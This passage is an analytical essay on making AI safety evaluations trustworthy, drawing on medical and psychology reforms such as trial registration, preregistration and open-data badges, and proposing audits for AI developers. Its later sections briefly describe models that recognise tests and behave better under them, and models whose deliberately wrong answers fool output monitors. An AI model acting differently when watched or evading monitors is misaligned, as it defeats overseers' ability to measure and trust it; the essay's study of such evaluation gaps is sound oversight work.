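In October Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A right of veto can still influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited back. METR takes no payment for these reviews, but it accepts free use of the models and can't do the work unless a company gives it access. The November terms are the best of the three because under them readers know when something is missing.

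Outside reviewers also depend on the company to notice its own problems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had only recently discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse. Reviewers could not have found that gap by reading the earlier risk report, though they might have found it in an afternoon by testing the filters. METR also worked from records and interviews for its November assessment, and did not test Anthropic's unreleased models.

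Illinois will need far more of this work than volunteers now do. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one of the four risks in one company's report. If six companies each needed four assessments of that size every year, the work would take about 660 person-weeks, or roughly 14 people working full time. The industry can afford that, but it may be harder to find 14 people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a frontier developer.

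## When a practice spreads, does it do what it was meant to do?

A law can make every large AI developer publish safety evaluations, but those evaluations may still not be informative. In medicine, psychology and economics alike, some practices became common before anybody checked whether they worked.

### Intervals that authors ignored

Until the 1980s, many medical papers reported their results only as p values. A p value measures how surprising the data would be if a treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. A confidence interval gives more information. Suppose a drug trial estimates a 20% fall in deaths, with an interval from a 45% fall to a 5% rise. The interval shows that the drug might prevent almost half of the deaths, but a careless reader told only that the result is not significant might conclude that the drug does nothing.

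The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman wanted authors to report confidence intervals instead of significance tests. As an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in the mid-1980s, he told authors who were revising papers to remove every reference to statistical significance. *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (Fidler, Thomason and colleagues, 2004) examined 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. The share that relied only on p values fell from 63% to 5%, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Rothman later edited *Epidemiology*, which refused to publish significance tests. *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) reports that over 90% of *Epidemiology*'s articles in 2000 included confidence intervals and none included a p value.

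Very few of these authors mentioned the intervals when they discussed their results. The same thing happened at *Psychological Science* thirty years later, according to its figures on interpretation. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, which examined articles in a veterinary journal from 1997 to 2017, also found that authors left most intervals uninterpreted. In 61% of the discussion sections that reported intervals, authors treated at least some of them as significance tests, which discards the extra information that intervals provide.

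Many researchers may not have known how else to use a confidence interval. Fidler asked 180 psychology and ecology students to pick the correct description of one from a list, and only 22% did. Intervals still helped students avoid one serious mistake. When she showed 55 ecology students a non-significant result from a small study, 44% took it as evidence of no effect when it was presented with a significance test, but only 18% did when it was presented with an interval.

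An interval is also useful to readers even if the author doesn't interpret it, because anyone combining the results of several trials needs to know how precise each one is. Rothman's rule therefore gave readers better information, although it did little to change how authors reasoned.

### Did registration make trials more honest?

Trial registration was supposed to stop researchers from choosing their main result after seeing the data. A trial often measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant is:

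1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Naming one primary outcome in advance, and judging the drug by it, keeps that chance at 5%.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Null results became much more common after the American registry opened in 2000.

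| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to present those outcomes as the main result, about half could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

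Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials were no tougher in that respect. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin said they could not establish that registration caused the change.

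The study's list of trials gives another reason for doubt. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000. Their investigators could not have registered them at the planning stage because the registry did not exist, and some trials had been recruiting patients for years by the time it opened. Registration could still have stopped these investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the original plans. The study is better evidence that honesty in trials improved around 2000 than that the registry caused the improvement.

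### Late entries and switched outcomes

Registration can constrain researchers only if they register before they have results. Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, checked 152 trials that leading medical journals published in the first two and a half years after the 2005 deadline. Recruitment had begun before registration in 118 of them. Most of those investigators had broken no rule, since the editors had given trials already under way until September 2005 to register. The primary outcome field was blank in 59 of the original entries, though 48 of these had the information elsewhere in the entry.

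Late registration is harder to excuse twenty years later. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials that were submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 and had not been properly registered in advance. Most had been registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had not been registered at all. Other journals published most of the trials that *The BMJ* rejected. In all, 155 of the 176 were published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the medical editors' rule. Only about a sixth of the published papers openly disclosed the problem.

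These figures show that one journal's check achieves little if an author can take the paper elsewhere. They can't be used to estimate how common late registration is, because *The BMJ*'s editors had picked out the trials as suspicious. Asking authors was also unreliable, since 60 of the 72 who had registered late and answered a question about it said that they had registered in advance. Some authors also change a trial's start date in the registry to make a late registration look early, so Blanco and colleagues took the dates from the manuscripts.

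Even a properly registered trial can report different outcomes from the ones it planned. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015 with its original plan or registry entry. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed departures from the plan. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 undeclared outcomes, an average of more than five per trial.

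The 58 trials include some whose only fault was a missing or extra secondary outcome, so that figure overstates how many had a misleading main result. About one trial in five did not report a planned primary outcome. The standard was lenient in one respect, because Goldacre and colleagues counted any change as correct reporting if the trial's authors disclosed it, whatever the reason for the change.

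All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, the reporting guideline that requires authors to disclose such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, which had helped create the registration rule, rejected every letter. Some editors did not seem to understand that authors could change an outcome as long as they disclosed it.

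A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), combined audits covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some researchers had disclosed the change, so the share of misleading papers is lower.

Registration has made switched outcomes much easier to catch, but it has not prevented them. Before 2000, readers usually could not tell that a paper's main outcome had started as a minor one. The evidence is now public, but someone has to spend up to seven hours comparing the documents for each trial, and an editor has to act on the result.

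### Plans with room to improvise

Psychologists hoped preregistration would prevent p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
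| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Chose the sample size with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample | 216 | 116 |

A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. The preregistered studies were better designed in this respect, but van den Akker and colleagues found no robust evidence that these studies involved less p-hacking. The difference in effect size could have been due to chance.

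The test may have missed a real benefit, because the researchers had to count results differently in the two groups. In preregistered papers, they could look up the planned hypotheses and count only those. In the other papers, they counted nearly every statistical result, including minor ones that an author had little reason to manipulate. This may be why they found only 68% positive results in papers that weren't preregistered, when several studies that focused on a paper's main hypothesis had found 79% to 96%. Selection could instead make preregistration look more effective than it is. Psychologists who preregister are probably more careful already, and that could explain their larger samples as much as preregistration does.

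Many psychologists also departed from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies that had earned a badge at *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed the plan completely. One disclosed all its changes, and nine disclosed none. A change can be sensible, as when too few people volunteer, but a reader who sees the badge and doesn't open the plan will assume the researchers kept to it.

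In economics, registration and analysis plans can be studied separately, because researchers who register a trial with the American Economic Association give basic facts about it and choose whether to add a detailed analysis plan. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

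In one test, Brodeur and colleagues counted the results that fell just above and just below a significance threshold. Without p-hacking or biased publication, the two counts should be about equal. If 60 results narrowly pass for every 40 that narrowly fail, p-hacking or biased publication probably accounts for some of the 60. They found no sign that registration alone reduced this surplus, but articles with an analysis plan did have less of it around the 5% threshold, the one economists care about most.

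The finding is plausible, because an entry that says "we will study the effect on income" leaves dozens of ways to measure income. But Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its entry predated the end of the trial, so some economists may have registered when they already had data. Economists who volunteer a detailed plan may also already be less inclined to p-hack. Brodeur and colleagues warned that the benefit might shrink if journals required plans, since reluctant authors could write vague ones.

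### What an open data badge guaranteed

Badges made data sharing much more common at *Psychological Science*, and a quick inspection suggested that most of the badged data were complete. In *What's in a badge?*, Crüwell et al. (2023) tested the data more rigorously by trying to reproduce the results of all 14 research articles in the April 2019 issue, the first in which every research article had an open data badge. At least three people attempted each article, without help from its authors.

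Of the 14 badged articles, one was exactly reproducible and three were reproducible with trivial differences. Six were partly reproducible, and the other four mostly or entirely failed. Because the sample is so small, the success rate for badged papers in general could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%.

At least six of the articles came without analysis code. The journal told authors in its guidelines to provide the code, but the badge application form did not mention it, and the journal awarded badges largely based on that form. After the audit, the editor apologised for the discrepancy and rewrote the form, and several authors added the missing files. Crüwell and colleagues suggested that journals try to reproduce the results during peer review, as economics and political science journals now do.

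### Model cards and safety scores

Machine learning developers often leave parts of standard documents blank too. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short descriptions of a model, its intended uses and its limitations. In a study published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on how they had trained the model, but fewer than one in five cards described its limitations.

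Most of those models were small. The largest developers now publish long system cards, in which results that outsiders can't check are a more common problem than blank sections. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a typical gap, in which a company reports how often its model refused harmful requests but withholds the requests and the instructions given to the people who scored the answers. This is their judgement of current practice, not a count, but it fits the low transparency scores that large developers received in 2025.

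Publishing more scores may not help if the scores mean different things. One common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in getting a model to break its own rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the tests differ or don't measure what they are supposed to.

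An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Two companies have identical models that comply with a harmful request 5% of the time. One company tries each request once and reports 5%. The other tries each request ten times and counts a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it will report about 40%, by the same calculation as for the trial with ten outcomes, and its more thorough testing will make its model appear eight times as dangerous.

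Scoring the answers is another source of error. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Alexander Panfilov and colleagues, who found that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested. A model that does this is safer than its score suggests, while one trained only to avoid the phrases a monitor looks for would be less safe than its score suggests.

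The hardest problem is that a model can recognise when it is being tested, which has no real counterpart in drug trials. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, and that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the true rate of 5%.

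### Should requirements wait for better tests?

If safety evaluations have such serious flaws, conferences and regulators could reasonably hold off on requiring them. A bad test can do more harm than no test, because a company can cite a pass as a reason to release a dangerous model. A rule might also entrench today's methods, and staff running required tests have less time to invent better ones.

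The history of confidence intervals gives this argument some support. Fidler complained that reformers had promoted intervals for decades with hardly any research into whether people would understand them. If reformers had first tested whether students understood intervals, they might have found the common mistakes early and changed their teaching.

However, delaying a reform does not by itself produce that research. Psychology editors had much less success than Rothman. In 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported confidence intervals, while 98% of empirical articles in ten leading psychology journals still reported significance tests. Psychologists had therefore gone much longer without the reform, but in 2006 Fidler wrote that the basic questions had still received little study.

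Vishwarupe and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the details of a measurement should be published before it is sound, because researchers find its flaws by trying to reproduce it. The history of trial registries seems to support this view. Early entries were late and vague, but journals kept requiring registration and it improved. Blanco and colleagues cite a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013, and later studies that found 59% among rheumatology trials and 69% among Swiss trials. These samples differ too much to form a proper trend, but the rise is so large that the choice of trials is unlikely to explain all of it.

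Other evidence is less encouraging. In the 2023 review, later audits did not find fewer switched outcomes than earlier ones. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a more recent check of gastroenterology journals, found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials. In one experiment, sending peer reviewers the details of a trial's registration did not help. Many authors also still don't interpret confidence intervals, though they have had about forty years to get used to them.

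A practice therefore doesn't reliably improve with use. The clearest improvement came at *Psychological Science*, where outsiders compared the badges with the data and an editor could change the form. COMPare's auditors did equally careful work, but the journals didn't publish most of their letters. A rule that brings in thousands of safety reports will give auditors more to examine, but it won't make anyone examine the reports or respond to the findings.

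Readers can learn from even a poor registry entry that a trial exists, and the entry doesn't make the drug look safer. A poor safety evaluation, however, can make a model look safer than it is. This suggests requiring disclosure now but being much slower to treat a good score as permission to release. A developer would have to publish how it tested a model and what it found, but could not cite the result as proof of safety until someone had shown that the test works. The three-tier proposal for NeurIPS similarly limits what authors may conclude from evidence that nobody else can examine.

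### A rule that is hard to satisfy on paper

Each of the earlier failures suggests something that a requirement for safety evaluations should contain.

| What went wrong | What the requirement would contain |
|---|---|
| Registered late, or changed the dates | A plan lodged with an outside body before testing begins, which the developer cannot edit afterwards |
| Registered without a detailed plan | The exact model version, number of attempts, scoring method and result that would count as dangerous |
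| Switched outcomes without disclosure | A list of every test run and every change to the plan, including abandoned tests |
| Shared data but not code | Everything needed to rerun the test, open to the public or to approved reviewers in confidence |
| Printed intervals but ignored them | A statement of which decision the result affected, and what result would have changed it |
| Refused to publish corrections | Auditors who can publish their findings without the developer's permission |

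Some of these could still become empty formalities. A company can write that a test "informed" its decision when the decision was already made, so that statement would be more credible if the company had to name the threshold in its plan. Navaie's proposed code for safety research includes seven measures against gaming, and he says that records kept under it would be harder to misuse as a substitute for real compliance. People who scored eight papers by the code's principles agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the code is usable, but not that it would stop a determined company from gaming it.

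Auditors would not have to rerun every test. If a developer reports 50 tests and misreports 10 of them, an auditor who reruns five at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The developer must not know in advance which five will be rerun, or it will be careful only with those. Finding a misreported test must also have consequences, such as a wider audit that the developer pays for.

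Rerunning a test can show that the developer reported it honestly, but not that the test can detect danger. To check that, an auditor could secretly train some copies of a model to have a known dangerous behaviour and see whether the developer's test finds it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of the altered copies, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If it catches 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

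Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour a model develops on its own, and a model that recognises tests could pass this one too. Car regulators had a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Since 2017 the European Union has also tested new car models on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to check a random sample of a model's real work, with protection for users' privacy, and compare the rate of misbehaviour in that sample with the rate in the tests. A large gap would be evidence that the tests were misleading. But this check can begin only once people are using the model, which is too late if the danger was serious enough to justify stopping the release.
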